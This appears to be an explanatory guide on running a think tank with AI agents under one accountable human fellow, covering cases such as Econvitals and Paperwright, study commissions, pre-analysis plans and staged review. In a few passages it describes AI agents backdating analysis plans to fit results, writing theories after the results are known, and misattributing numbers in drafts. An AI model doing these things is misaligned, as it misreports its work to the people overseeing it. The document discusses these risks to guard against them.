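# Running a think tank with AI agents and one accountable fellow

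## What a think tank produces and which parts agents now do

A think tank researches public policy and tries to inform or influence the people who decide it. Most depend on grants and donations, and a few are part of governments. Their best-known product is the report, a long study of a question such as whether a subsidy worked, usually with advice at the end. Think tanks supplement their reports with shorter briefs, data trackers, testimony to legislatures and seminars.

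A single-fellow think tank would produce the same things with one human on its staff, a fellow who directs the organisation, sets its priorities and answers for what it publishes. AI agents gather the data, build the models and draft the reports. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, code and files. No established institution appears to work wholly this way, but during 2026 a few economists and think-tank heads ran close versions and published the results, so forecasts are no longer the only evidence.

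### The work and who usually does it

Someone first has to pick a question. They might decide to spend the next year on rural broadband rather than city rents, then narrow that topic to something evidence can settle. In most think tanks, this person is one of many senior researchers, usually called fellows. Funders and the legislative calendar also influence the choice.

Research assistants, often recent graduates, then do most of the collecting and cleaning of evidence, which includes official statistics, programme records, interviews and earlier studies. The next step is modelling, which in policy research can mean anything from a regression (an estimate of how one quantity moves with another while others stay fixed) to a simulation of a whole economy. The senior researcher typically chooses the design and the assistant writes the code. They share the drafting, and the split varies a good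 deal between offices. Colleagues or outside experts review the draft, an editor tightens it and tracks down the references, and other staff publish it.

After publication, researchers still have to brief officials, talk to reporters and bring together people who disagree. Katherine Salinas, in a commentary for ORF Middle East, attributes think tanks' reputation to their analysis, subject knowledge and ability to turn complicated information into recommendations. Salinas expects bringing people together to matter more as the amount of machine-written text grows.

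A think tank report is longer than its argument. *Already Being Built* (Wallsten 2026), a study of six American broadband subsidy programmes, gives the headline result for every programme in a single table near the front. The rest includes chapters on the data, methods and programmes, and appendices of data sources, regression results and robustness tables, which show whether a finding holds when the analyst changes an assumption. The document is more than ninety pages long. A policymaker may read five of them, but a research assistant spends months on the others, and a critic will start there.

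The White House Council of Economic Advisers, which Furman (2026) likens to an in-house think tank in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, gives a sense of how many people this work takes. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired it under President Obama and had worked there as a junior staffer under President Clinton. The council has about 35 people. Roughly ten are senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and another ten or so are junior staff planning or pursuing a doctorate. As a junior, Furman wrote short analyses and memos on new data, drafted reports, worked on the forecast and helped with speeches. As chair, he sat in meetings, briefed the President, testified to Congress and kept in touch with academics. Furman distinguishes the two jobs by how the work was done much more than by talent. A junior mostly produced analysis at a computer and emailed it to whoever needed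 it, while the chair mostly had to be there in person.

### What an agent can take over

An agent works in a loop, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives one answer and waits. The model drafts a plan, calls a tool, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step, until it reaches a stopping point. If a researcher asks whether a city's rent subsidy cut evictions, an agent might search for court records, find that they exist only as scanned pages, write a program to extract the text, discover that one year is missing, fill the gap from a second source, and run the comparison, all without further input from the researcher. This makes an agent useful for research, but it also creates a difficulty, because no human made the research decision to fill the gap from a second source.

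Agents can now do most of the computer work in a study. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and his colleagues had spent months on a study of voting by mail. They collected and cleaned election data, coded when each place changed its rules, and ran the estimates. According to Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution*, Claude, Anthropic's language model, replicated and extended that work in under an hour for about ten dollars. The test was a fairly easy one because the original researchers had already found the question and the design, which gave the agent a worked example to follow.

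Furman estimates that AI, guided by senior people, could do 95 percent of what he did as a junior staffer. He is relying on memory rather than measurement, but he has held both the junior and senior jobs. He thinks about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 did, but says that AI directed by him alone could not replace all of it. Former colleagues reacted badly to even a milder version of the claim, and Irwin (2026) collected their replies in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*.

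### How much the human hands over

When an organisation uses AI agents, a reader most needs to know when a human looks at the work. Saying only that it "uses AI agents" leaves this out, so it helps to name the three degrees of delegation.

The lightest use of AI is *assistance*, in which a researcher does the study, gives AI small jobs along the way, and treats its output as raw material. On Think Tanks' *DARA, trust and the next stage of AI in think tanks* (2026) describes this as common practice. Researchers use AI to scan literature, summarise documents, translate, test arguments and produce first drafts, while communications staff use it for newsletters and social media. Some heads of think tanks know this happens, and others only suspect it.

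Under *stage approval*, the human sets the question and the design, and the agents do the study. They produce a dataset, then estimates, then a draft. The human inspects the result of each stage and either approves it or sends it back, so that mistakes can be caught before the next stage builds on them. The human may never write any code or first drafts.

In an *unattended run*, agents carry a study from the commission (the written instruction that starts it) to the finished paper with no human step in between. Jason Furman built a private system called Paperwright that does this. In the podcast *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), he describes typing one sentence and getting a 90-page paper three hours later. He posts such papers in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* with a warning that nobody has verified them and that they are not his views. Project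 APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the University of Zurich has produced more than a thousand policy evaluations end to end. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) write that papers of this sort now look like real ones, and ask whether anyone should trust them.

The single-fellow think tank belongs under stage approval. The fellow answers for what the organisation publishes, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a study without having looked at how it was made. With assistance alone, one person could produce only about as much as one well-equipped researcher, and there would be little reason to call the result an institution.

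Moving from stage approval to unattended runs takes no new technology, only a fellow who stops checking the work. Sometimes the fellow chooses this because a product is needed too quickly or is too minor to hold up for a reading. It can also happen gradually as the volume of work grows. At three hours a paper, a single system could give the fellow two 90-page papers every working day, which makes 180 pages before anyone opens the code. A fellow who approved all of it by evening would still officially be using stage approval, but would be unlikely to have checked the work closely. The pace of publication can therefore indicate how much review an organisation's work gets, which its description of its own methods may not.

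### The nearest real cases

Econvitals, a site that tracks the American economy, is the best-known case. Furman launched it on October 23, 2026. Irwin (2026) reports in *AI economic research is getting really good* that Furman made it in his spare time with a little help from research assistants, a lot from Claude, and some cross-checking by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Irwin estimates, without giving a breakdown, that this much analysis used to take thousands of hours of labour and a seven-figure budget.

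The site produces much of what a think tank does. One tool scores speeches by Federal Reserve officials by whether they lean towards higher or lower interest rates. A simulator built on FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, lets visitors trace the effects of a shock. The site emails notes within minutes of new official figures for any of fourteen indicators, and also produces daily, weekly and monthly briefings.

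Other economists have started to use the site. Two days after it opened, Menzie Chinn, who writes the blog Econbrowser, called it the new "go to" website in *EconVitals* (Chinn 2026) and added it to the links for his students. In November he reproduced graphs that Furman had made with the simulator in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact* (Chinn 2026). These posts are evidence that a specialist finds the site useful, but weaker evidence that its numbers are right, since neither post reports a check of them.

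According to the Econvitals sign-up page, Claude writes everything on the site, and it goes out without human review, except for Furman's own Occasional Posts and anything marked otherwise. Readers are asked to write in about anything "from the smallest typo to the largest omission". The most prominent one-professor research outfit therefore publishes most of its work unreviewed, with readers acting as reviewers afterwards. That may be reasonable for a note on this morning's inflation figure, because readers can quickly check the official number and mistakes are easy to correct, but it would be less so for a report that tells a government to cancel a programme.

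Scott Wallsten's broadband study fits stage approval much better. Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank. In *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI*, Wallsten (2026) reports finishing in about two weeks, with no research assistant, a project that would once have taken a year with one. He set the questions and designs and reviewed the results at each step. Claude did the data work, the estimates and some of the drafting, and Codex recomputed the regressions with its own code. Wallsten read some of the code but not all of it, so even here some of the code had no human review. The case also covers only one study, at an institute that still has a staff and boards.

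By its own description, the AI Conformity Institute comes closest to a think tank run with AI agents and one accountable fellow. *An AI-Native Institution* lists one human, the founding director Will Devine, and "AI Workers" grouped into a research division, an editorial team and a data operation. By this account, human editorial judgement directs and reviews the editorial team's output.

The AI Conformity Institute's flagship product is a joint report by a Council of seven AI models, though the sample cover lists eight. A visitor submits a question, and the models write separate analyses, debate them and sign a report that the visitor can download. The institute advertises the report as peer-reviewed, but in the procedure it describes, only the models that wrote the analyses debate them. This account comes from the institute itself, and is better evidence that a founder can staff an organisation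 this way than that the reports are good. The lack of a human signature matters most, because the models cannot lose a job or a reputation over a bad report. A reader who finds an error can hold only the director accountable, and the director is not a signatory.

Beyond these three, the search found mostly related arrangements rather than other single-fellow think tanks. iNNOV8, a think tank in Sulaymaniyah, Iraq, launched an AI researcher called DARA in 2026. DARA proposes topics, selects methods and drafts papers under the guidance of in-house researchers. On Think Tanks reports that iNNOV8 labels the output as AI-generated and promises to keep it separate from its human authors' work. This is also stage approval, but several humans share the task. Hall's *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, part of a series that OpenAI funds, describes a new lab that is nearly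 the opposite of a single-fellow organisation. Its researchers were hired from the United States, Britain, Rwanda, Singapore and Japan, and each has a subscription to Anthropic's coding agent. Journalism may be further along. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* profiles five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use agents to report, edit and publish.

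The list is short, and its cases are recent. By early December 2026, Econvitals had been running for six weeks and DARA for about half a year. None of the think-tank cases has run long enough for anyone to count its mistakes over several years, or to see what happens when a powerful opponent attacks one of its reports. Most of the people describing these experiments also ran them.

DARA's first paper, as On Think Tanks summarises it, separates three questions: whether a think tank may use AI, whether it must disclose the use, and whether anyone can trust the output. A think tank run by one fellow with AI agents has already decided to use AI, and it can disclose this in a paragraph on the inside cover. Trust is harder to establish because it requires both sound work and a person who can answer for it. The work is sound if the data match their description in the report, the comparison is fair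 and the conclusion follows. Even then, the fellow may be unable to answer for it, having done little of the work and being unable to read all of it.

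## Setting priorities and commissioning a study

The fellow's first job is to decide what the agents will work on. When a study took an assistant a year, researchers dropped many weak ideas as too expensive before collecting any data. *All Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Trending* describes cost and credibility as two important filters on research and predicts that AI will greatly weaken both. Cost has already fallen a long way. With *ZeroPaper*, a template for having agents write finance and macroeconomics papers, a $200 monthly subscription covers roughly 100 papers, or about $2 each. Paying for the model by usage would cost about $2,000 a paper, so the low figure depends on a flat-rate plan that the seller could change. At $2 a paper, a fellow can afford to study nearly anything but still has limited time to judge the results.

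### Hundreds of papers in half a day

In the best-known demonstration, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) mass-produced papers on predicting stock returns. They combined items from company accounts into 31,460 signals, numbers that might predict which shares will do well. They dropped duplicates and signals that covered too few companies or had less than 30 years of data, which left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 passed a basic test of statistical significance. Only 640 passed once the test used broader groups of shares and gave large companies more weight, and 183 held up after they allowed for six known drivers of returns. A last comparison with more than 200 published predictors left 96.

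All of that was conventional statistics and took about a day of computing. One language model then gave each signal a respectable name, so that current assets divided by a measure of earnings became "Operating Liquidity Margin". Another wrote three complete papers about each signal, 288 in all, each with a different theory of why the pattern exists.

The final version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in March. The pair now used Claude Opus 4.1 to generate 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, four on each of 95 signals, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. According to the project page for *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, one paper in each set explains the pattern by the slow spread of news among investors, one by how firms produce, and one by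 how households consume, while the fourth leaves the choice of theory open.

The four papers on a signal share the same results, which give no reason to prefer one theory over another. The theories were written after the results were known, a practice researchers call HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). The professors listed their machine-written papers under the author name I. M. Harking.

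Stock returns suit this treatment unusually well, because one database yields thousands of variables and the field has standard ways to test them. Few policy questions are like that. Even so, a paper can now have a theory, a literature review and a significant result even if nobody began with a question. Chen responded in *Prompts-to-Paper* by using AI to aim for a single paper worth reading. Its topic was whether technology shares could protect investors from an AI disaster, and Chen went through several failed models to produce it.

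### Publishing less, or studying what nobody has studied

Dan Baer, interim president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which has nearly 300 researchers, believes think tanks may be right to publish less. In *Mission over Model*, Baer (2026) reports early signs that funders expect them to publish more. The funders reason that if a report used to take six months, AI should make it much quicker.

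Baer argues that when good overviews were hard to find, Carnegie could drop off a report on nuclear proliferation at Senate offices and expect people to read it. An explainer on the Balkans was useful because there were few others, but AI now writes decent explainers on almost anything. Baer pictures Carnegie's past work as a pyramid, with short expository pieces at the bottom, syntheses of existing research in the middle and a small amount of novel research at the top. He expects the lower two layers to shrink and novel research, which is slow, to take most of the effort.

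He says he holds these ideas weakly, and they favour an institution with established experts. But they apply even more strongly to a think tank with one fellow, because every extra publication draws on the same person's limited attention.

There is a good case for doing more. *Project APE* says the motive behind the Zurich project is that most policies, "probably millions of them globally", never get a rigorous evaluation. If an evaluation costs a few dollars, a think tank can evaluate even a county's bus subsidy, and a rough estimate may be better than none. Baer makes part of this case himself. He writes that a searchable, translated archive of every EU foreign ministry's statements from 1998 to 2024 was always possible but too expensive for a policy research organisation. AI makes such collections affordable.

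Low cost alone does not lead people to neglected questions, though. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* discusses a study that found AI-assisted science had become more concentrated around popular topics, with less exchange between papers. Sometimes the evidence policymakers need already exists. *Evidence Aggregation*, from BITSS, a group that promotes transparency in social science, describes their problem as reaching the evidence and picking out what works.

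The effect of data centres on electricity prices shows how crowded a topic can get. In October 2026, *Data Centers and Electricity Prices* (McDonald, 2026) examined conflicting claims from many midterm election ads, which blamed data centres for higher prices, and the Energy Secretary, who credited them with lowering prices. Furman had posted a paper by Claude on the question, dated October 2, that found no detectable change in household prices and lower industrial prices where the facility was large. Later that month, EconoTimes published *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). In November, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) described a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper that estimated increases of $5.40 per megawatt-hour for industry and $1.70 for households.

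A fellow would contribute far more by working out why two of these papers disagree about whether industrial prices rise or fall than by commissioning another estimate, which would add little. Agents could do much of the computing cheaply.

### Choosing the question

The fellow can put each candidate topic through five questions before spending much on it.

1. Which decision is pending? There should be a vote, budget, rule or contract renewal, preferably with a date. A study that arrives a month after the vote may still be good research, but it has missed its main use.
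2. Who can act on the answer? "The government" is too vague. For data centres it might be a state utility commission that has to decide whether they should pay a separate electricity tariff.
3. What finding would change the decision? The fellow writes down a number, or at least a direction, that would lead the commission to act differently. If every plausible result points to the same vote, the topic can go.
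4. Do the data exist, and may the organisation use them? An agent can do most of this search, so it is a sensible first task to delegate.
5. Does the fellow know the field well enough to judge the answer? A fair test is whether the fellow can say in advance what a suspicious result would look like.

The last question should rule out many topics. A housing specialist who studies kidney dialysis payments because the data are easy to get will receive a fluent report but have little idea whether the clinics in it are comparable. Wallsten (2026) argues from experience in *AI Can Produce Research. Who Will Produce Researchers?* that as answers become easier to produce, there will be more of them, and someone still has to notice when a persuasive one rests on a misleading comparison.

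Cohen (2026), in *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, warns that academics who rely too heavily on AI risk becoming "paper-thin", and Baer argues that writing a report also builds the writer's expertise. So a fellow who delegates all the drafting may become a worse judge of topics in a field they once knew well.

Agents can help rank ideas. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes a group of 11 models from seven providers that does this, among other jobs. *Coding Agents for Academic Research* offers a scoring sheet for choosing which survey experiment to replicate. It gives 15 percent of the marks to fit with the researcher's field and 10 percent each to data availability and impact, which here means journals, citations and active debate. The top 18 candidates then enter a tournament in which one agent argues for each paper in a brief of five or six pages and another picks the winner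 of each pairing. A think tank could keep the method and replace the impact criterion with a named decision-maker and a deadline.

However, a ranking depends on the quality of the list it starts from, and the published literature is a poor guide to what officials are about to decide. Furman imagines a Council of Economic Advisers with a skeleton staff, in which the remaining humans talk often with economists and policy people inside and outside the administration, partly to get new ideas. The fellow would need to do the same.

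### Writing the commission

An agent given an unclear instruction may well make a reasonable guess and carry on, where a human assistant would usually come back and ask. The fellow therefore has to settle in the commission anything they would not want guessed. Harvard Physics' *Find promising research leads* warns against simply asking a model to come up with a research project on a topic, which it says is the prompt almost every researcher tries first.

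Furman publishes the prompts behind his papers. The prompt for his paper on data centres is a little over 200 words long and contains most of what a commission needs.

Commissioning a study starts with a question that specifies a comparison group. The question here should be whether a county's first data centre raises electricity prices "relative to counties that have not yet had one". That group includes counties that will get a data centre later, which are probably more like the early counties than places where no developer wants to build.

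The prompt next names the federal survey of electric utilities from which Claude should build county prices. Opening dates are harder to find, so Claude should use air-pollution permits for backup diesel generators as a sign that a data centre has opened, and check them against other records. Claude must also record the terms of use for every source, because an organisation that is not allowed to share its data cannot publish a full replication package (the data and code others need to reproduce its results).

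The prompt then specifies the estimators, the statistical methods that turn data into an answer. Counties got their first data centres in different years, so an older method, two-way fixed effects, can use counties that already have one as the comparison for counties that have just got one. If prices in the earlier group are still adjusting, the answer can be badly wrong. The prompt specifies two newer methods that avoid this, Sun-Abraham and Callaway-Sant'Anna, with the older one as a benchmark. It also requires a second approach, so that the result does not depend on one design.

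Finally, the prompt counts a precise null result as a finding and calls for a statement of what it rules out, in dollars on a household bill. A study may find no effect because there is none or because the study is too weak to detect one. The commission should therefore specify the smallest effect that would matter, and allow a claim of "no meaningful effect" only if the results exclude an effect that large.

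The data-centre paper shows why this needs settling beforehand. It estimates a change in household prices of −0.4 log points (about −0.4 percent), with a standard error of 0.7. The usual 95 percent range, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about −1.8 to +1.0, so it excludes a rise of 2.1 percent like the one in the MIT paper. But the data-centre paper also gives a wider range, meant to hold under weaker assumptions, of roughly −5 to +4.5, which includes a 2.1 percent rise.

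Take a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month at 18.31 cents each, the July 2026 price that EconoTimes cites. The wider range rules out a rise of more than about $7.60 a month but leaves room for one of $3.50, which is what 2.1 percent comes to. A regulator might care a good deal about $3.50. (The comparison is loose, because Furman's paper measures what a first data centre does to prices in its own county, while the MIT figure is for American residential rates.)

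The prompt has no instruction about when to stop and ask because nobody would be there to answer. When the fellow approves each stage, that instruction may be the most valuable part of the commission. It should list the surprises that should halt the work, such as a missing year of data or a comparison group that was already following a different trend. Some instructions belong in every commission. In Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*, Andy Hall says he always tells Claude Code to test every piece of code before reporting a task complete.

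### How much the human had already designed

Furman presents his papers as an experiment in "essentially unassisted economic research" and says the topic is often a single line. For the paper he described in his podcast with Wallsten, he asked in one sentence what Britain's minimum wage increase had done to jobs, incomes and poverty, and the system had to find the comparison, the data and the methods.

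For the data-centre paper, by contrast, the prompt supplied most of the research design: the question, the comparison, the trick with the generator permits and the main estimators. More of the design was already in the software, since the prompt also refers to a ready-made routine for county prices and to "standard NBER floors", apparently minimum requirements for a paper in the style of the National Bureau of Economic Research.

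Another of Furman's prompts, for a paper on who buys new US government debt and how that affects interest rates, is even more detailed. It specifies the theoretical model to adapt, the data to use, and how to separate cause from trend. It also lists what earlier papers left undone and includes the start of a draft of what a referee would write about the paper's contribution.

Claude still did a great deal of the work on the data-centre paper. It dated the first facility in each of 182 counties, ran the estimates, built a model of how utilities recover their costs and wrote 65 pages. It also suggested that industrial prices fell near large facilities because the mix of customers had changed, an explanation that was not in the prompt. Calling the study "unassisted" is fair as a description of how it was carried out, but overstates Claude's part in conceiving it.

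Matt Grossmann raised the same issue when he asked Hall whether detailed prompting had made an AI study Hall's own project. To test this directly, a researcher could give the system the same topic twice, once as a single line and once as a full study design, and have experts judge both papers without knowing which was which. Furman's posted papers cannot settle the issue because each covers a different topic.

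The long prompt has a practical advantage whatever the answer, because it lets the fellow choose the comparison group before the study runs. With a one-line prompt, the fellow first sees that choice in a finished 90-page paper, when changing it means running the study again.

### The pre-analysis plan

A commission states what the agents should find out. Before seeing any results, the agents write a pre-analysis plan, which is a dated statement of exactly which tests they will run.

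Suppose a subsidy does nothing, and an agent tests it against 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold. There is a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, chance that at least one outcome looks significant. A report on that outcome alone would read like a discovery, and a language model could supply a theory for it in seconds. If the plan has already named the main outcome, readers can see that the report is about a different one.

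Plans also make failed tests harder to leave out. Paperwright, Furman's system, writes and time-stamps a plan before it has results. For the government debt paper, one planned test relied on surprises in the Treasury's borrowing announcements, but the Treasury's guidance had already revealed the news, leaving no surprise to measure. The paper reports this in full. Without a plan, it would have been easy to drop the test and lead with whatever worked.

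Forming a theory after seeing the data is sometimes legitimate. Novy-Marx and Velikov point out that Newton supposedly came up with his theory of gravity after seeing an apple fall, and they suggest judging such explanations partly by the new predictions they make. A plan allows this kind of exploration, as long as the fellow labels the results that came from it.

A plan's date does not prove that the plan was written before the analysis. Most policy studies use data that already exist, so an agent could run the analysis in minutes and then write a plan that "predicts" the results. The fellow can guard against this by keeping the outcome data from the agents until the plan is finished, and by depositing the plan with an outside registry. Writing the plan first also doesn't fix a bad comparison, because an agent can follow a poor design exactly.

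### A sample commission

Imagine a state called Calder that has paid every pharmacy in towns of under 5,000 people $15,000 a year since January 2024 to help it stay open. The legislature will vote in April 2027 on whether to continue. The fellow might write:

> Did the grant reduce pharmacy closures from 2024 to 2026? The health committee needs the answer before its April vote, so the draft is due on 1 March. Measure closures per 100 pharmacies per year. Compare eligible towns with Calder towns of 5,000 to 10,000 people, before the grant (2018 to 2023) and after it. Repeat the comparison with towns of under 5,000 in the two neighbouring states, which pay no such grant. Use the public licence registers and census populations. The health department lets us use its payment records if we name no pharmacy. Note the terms of any other source before downloading it. Estimate the effect as the change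 in eligible towns minus the change in the comparison towns, with a 95 percent range, and plot both groups for every year. The smallest effect that matters is 3 fewer closures per 100 pharmacies a year. Write that the grant worked if the whole range is a reduction of more than 3, that it did too little if the whole range falls short of 3, and that the result is inconclusive if the range includes 3. Write the pre-analysis plan before opening any closure records from 2024 onwards, and wait for the fellow's approval. Stop and ask if these data could not detect an effect of 3, if the groups were already drifting apart before 2024, if another pharmacy policy began at about the same time, or if a source needs replacing. Test all code, and link every number to its source or to the code that produced it.

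The threshold of 3 is the fellow's judgment and doesn't come from any dataset. At $15,000 a pharmacy, it means the state would pay $500,000 for each closure it prevents. Someone else might reasonably choose 2, which allows $750,000, or 5, which allows $300,000. The fellow has to choose before the results come in, because a later choice would be hard to distinguish from a preference about how the vote should go.

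## Dividing data gathering, modelling and drafting among agents

Once the fellow approves the Calder commission, agents could take the study to a finished report without anyone stepping in. Paperwright, which Furman built in August 2026, does this from a topic that someone types, sometimes a single word. Claude picks a question, reads the literature, gathers the data, writes and dates its analysis plan, runs the analysis and drafts the paper. Simulated referees criticise the draft. The system then traces every number, quotation and citation to its source, and withholds the paper if it can't trace a number.

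Paperwright wrote a 90-page paper on Britain's minimum wage while Furman taught a class and had lunch. Each of its papers comes with a replication package that holds every script and a list of data sources. Some also have a memo on how the run went. Furman has published a stage-by-stage explanation, *How Paperwright works*, and a non-working copy of the form for requesting a paper. The system is private, so outsiders can judge it only by its papers.

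A fellow who has to answer for the Calder report can't be away for the whole run. The stages can stay much the same, but the work has to pause between them so the fellow can review it.

### The stages and the stops

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Record to keep | What the fellow approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | The commission | Notes on earlier studies, their designs and estimates | Search terms, and the passage behind each note | That the question is still open |
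| Data collection | A list of permitted sources | Untouched copies of the raw files | Source, date and terms of use for each file | Any replacement source |
| Cleaning | Raw files | One table ready for analysis | Every row dropped, merged or changed, with the reason | Definitions, then the pre-analysis plan |
| Estimation or simulation | The clean table and the plan | Estimates, charts and failed tests | Code and output from every run | The results, before drafting starts |
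| Drafting | Approved results and literature notes | A full draft | A link from each number and quotation to its source | The argument and conclusions |
| Simulated review | Draft, plan, data and code | Objections and a revised draft | Each objection with its reply | Which objections to accept |
| Assembly | The revised draft and all the records | Report and replication package | The final version of every file | Publication |

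*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a system for developing economic theory, includes stops of this kind. A human steps in only at scheduled checkpoints or when the work fails one of the system's own tests, and the system logs every intervention. If the finished paper contains a strange assumption, someone can look up when it was added and who approved it. The demonstrations show that the workflow runs from start to finish, but they don't establish that its checks make the papers more reliable.

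Several of the seven approvals should take the fellow only minutes. The definitions, the plan and the results deserve a long review, because a mistake in any of them spoils all the work that follows.

### From earlier studies to a clean table

In August 2025, the economist Anton Korinek's *AI Agents for Economic Research* described a common design for the literature search. A lead agent splits the question into parts, starts a separate agent on each and combines what they find. For Calder, one agent might look for studies of pharmacy closures while another looks for evaluations of rural subsidies. With the systems Korinek examined, reviews that once took weeks took less than an hour, but the systems sometimes struggled to pick out the most important papers, especially in less established fields. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the fellow should still compare the agents'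 list of papers with the studies they already know.

The larger saving comes from having agents read the studies properly. BITSS estimates that a trained person needs five to six hours to extract the data from one study, because the key details are often scattered around the document. Thirty studies would take 150 to 180 hours. The search can also go beyond published work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that connect a model to a private collection of documents. In Calder, that could include the health department's internal reviews, if the department agreed.

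An agent can collect data by requesting a series from a database, as in Korinek's example of an agent that uses FRED, a large public database of economic statistics. Agents can also extract data from text that nobody had time to read. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten 2026), language models read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued from 2018 through October 2026, and recorded whether each paper thanked a human research assistant and whether it disclosed using AI. At two minutes a paper, a person would need about 390 hours. The share thanking an assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent after, a smaller drop than one might expect, though Wallsten points out that acknowledgments also depend on customs about whom to thank.

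Data cleaning includes some of the most important decisions. Suppose Calder cancels a pharmacy's licence and issues a new one whenever the pharmacy is sold. A script that counts cancelled licences would record each sale as a closure. If the grant made small-town pharmacies easier to sell, the study could find that the grant caused closures when it had kept the shops open. An agent might notice this, but the fellow should decide what counts as a closure, using records from before 2024 because the later ones are still off limits. The agents then write the pre-analysis plan using that definition.

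### Estimates, drafting and review

The agent should produce estimates by writing and running code, however good the model is at arithmetic. *Trusting your LLM*, by Dotter and Shao at the policy research firm Mathematica, found that running code made answers substantially more accurate, while models that only reasoned about the data made large errors. Models also differed in statistical skill, particularly on questions of cause and effect. Clear descriptions of the data helped, so the clean table should come with a note explaining every column.

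An experiment on 48 social-science papers gives some idea of how well agents carry out someone else's design. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues gave AI only the raw data and a description of the method. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an Economist article reporting that mistakes by the AI and by the human authors accounted for roughly equal shares of the discrepancies between the new results and the originals. With better models, the humans' share was larger. This is encouraging for a think tank in which the fellow approves the method before the agents apply it.

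Drafting introduces its own errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. In the Calder draft, the estimate from the neighbouring states might appear in the sentence about larger Calder towns. A search of the project's files would find the number and miss the error, so the provenance record has to link each number to the result the sentence describes. But a failed trace doesn't prove that a number is wrong, because most of the claims the study's checker couldn't certify were traceable.

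It helps to give the drafting agent very little source material. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which divides writing, checking and polishing among agents, used a deliberately small study for its tests. The agents got a script, its settings, a short brief and one file of results, so that a person could check every claim by hand. The Calder draft could likewise take all its estimates from one file that the fellow has approved.

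A simulated referee is another agent instructed to find fault. It should see the draft, the plan and the code, but probably not the writing agent's notes, which might lead it to make the same mistakes. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewing agent reran the code behind five first drafts and reproduced the reported numbers every time. It still asked for major revisions to four of them, mainly over the interpretation of those numbers. In one study, scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data. The writing agent had set a rule for handling such a case before seeing the results, but left the rule out of its abstract.

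The writing agents accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part. The findings may all have been good, but an agent that never rejects a correction might also accept a bad one, so the fellow should read the reviewer's findings as well as the revised draft.

### Two Paperwright papers

The data-centre paper found no detectable change in household electricity prices. Claude also built a model to explain how those prices could stay the same despite a huge new customer.

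Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on fixed costs such as wires and substations, and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour carries $10 of fixed cost. A data centre then buys another 1 million megawatt-hours and needs $5 million a year of new equipment. Spread over all customers, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to about $9.55. If the equipment costs $20 million a year instead, it rises to about $10.91, unless the data centre pays the difference. In the paper's model, prices for other customers rise only if the data centre pays too little towards the costs it causes, or if the utility's costs are growing anyway.

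Two rounds of simulated refereeing left two problems open. First, the main estimate treats counties as the unit, although the prices come from utilities. Neighbouring counties with the same utility share much of their price, so counting them separately can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Second, public records don't show how much power each facility uses. Agents could probably rerun the estimate by utility fairly quickly, and a fellow would send the paper back for that. Getting the power figures might mean months of asking companies, so the fellow would have to decide whether the paper was worth publishing without them. Paperwright had nobody to ask, and the paper came out with both problems unresolved.

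The Treasury paper changed more during the work. In the prompt, Furman predicted that interest rates would react more strongly to new government debt as private investors held a larger share of it and official reserve managers, such as foreign central banks, held a smaller one. Then the planned test of borrowing announcements failed.

The paper that remained was mostly about who buys the debt. It found that each type of investor takes roughly the same share of an extra dollar at auction as of the average dollar. For interest rates, it used a calibrated model, whose settings are chosen to fit known facts. In that model, the falling official share reduces the effect of surprise borrowing by between 0 and 37 percent, and the daily data can't show where in that range it falls.

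The model reverses the prompt's prediction of a larger effect. It looks right on the prompt's own assumptions, because if official buyers barely respond to price and private ones do, a market with fewer official buyers should absorb new debt more easily. Paperwright deserves credit for not changing the answer to fit the prompt. But it went on to write 73 pages, whereas a human assistant who had lost the main test and reversed the prediction would have told someone first. The fellow could then have dropped the topic, looked for better data or settled for a narrower paper.

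### Project APE and its thousand papers

Project APE has no stops either, and works on a much larger scale. David Yanagizawa-Drott had launched it by February 2026, when *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) described the system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes ideas, downloads public data, writes the analysis in the statistical language R, and drafts and revises the paper. According to *Project APE*, the system never simulates or invents data. The group of models that ranks the ideas also audits the code and reviews the drafts, so that no model is the sole reviewer of its own work.

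The papers then enter a tournament against published research from two leading economics journals. An AI judge compares two papers at a time without being told which one a machine wrote. The system also swaps their positions, because a judge may favour whichever paper it reads first. A rating method called TrueSkill turns the wins and losses into a ranking. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which analysed 912 APE papers and 41 human ones, reports that human papers won 82.9 percent of the match-ups. It attributes most of the gap to the quality of the ideas and a smaller part to execution.

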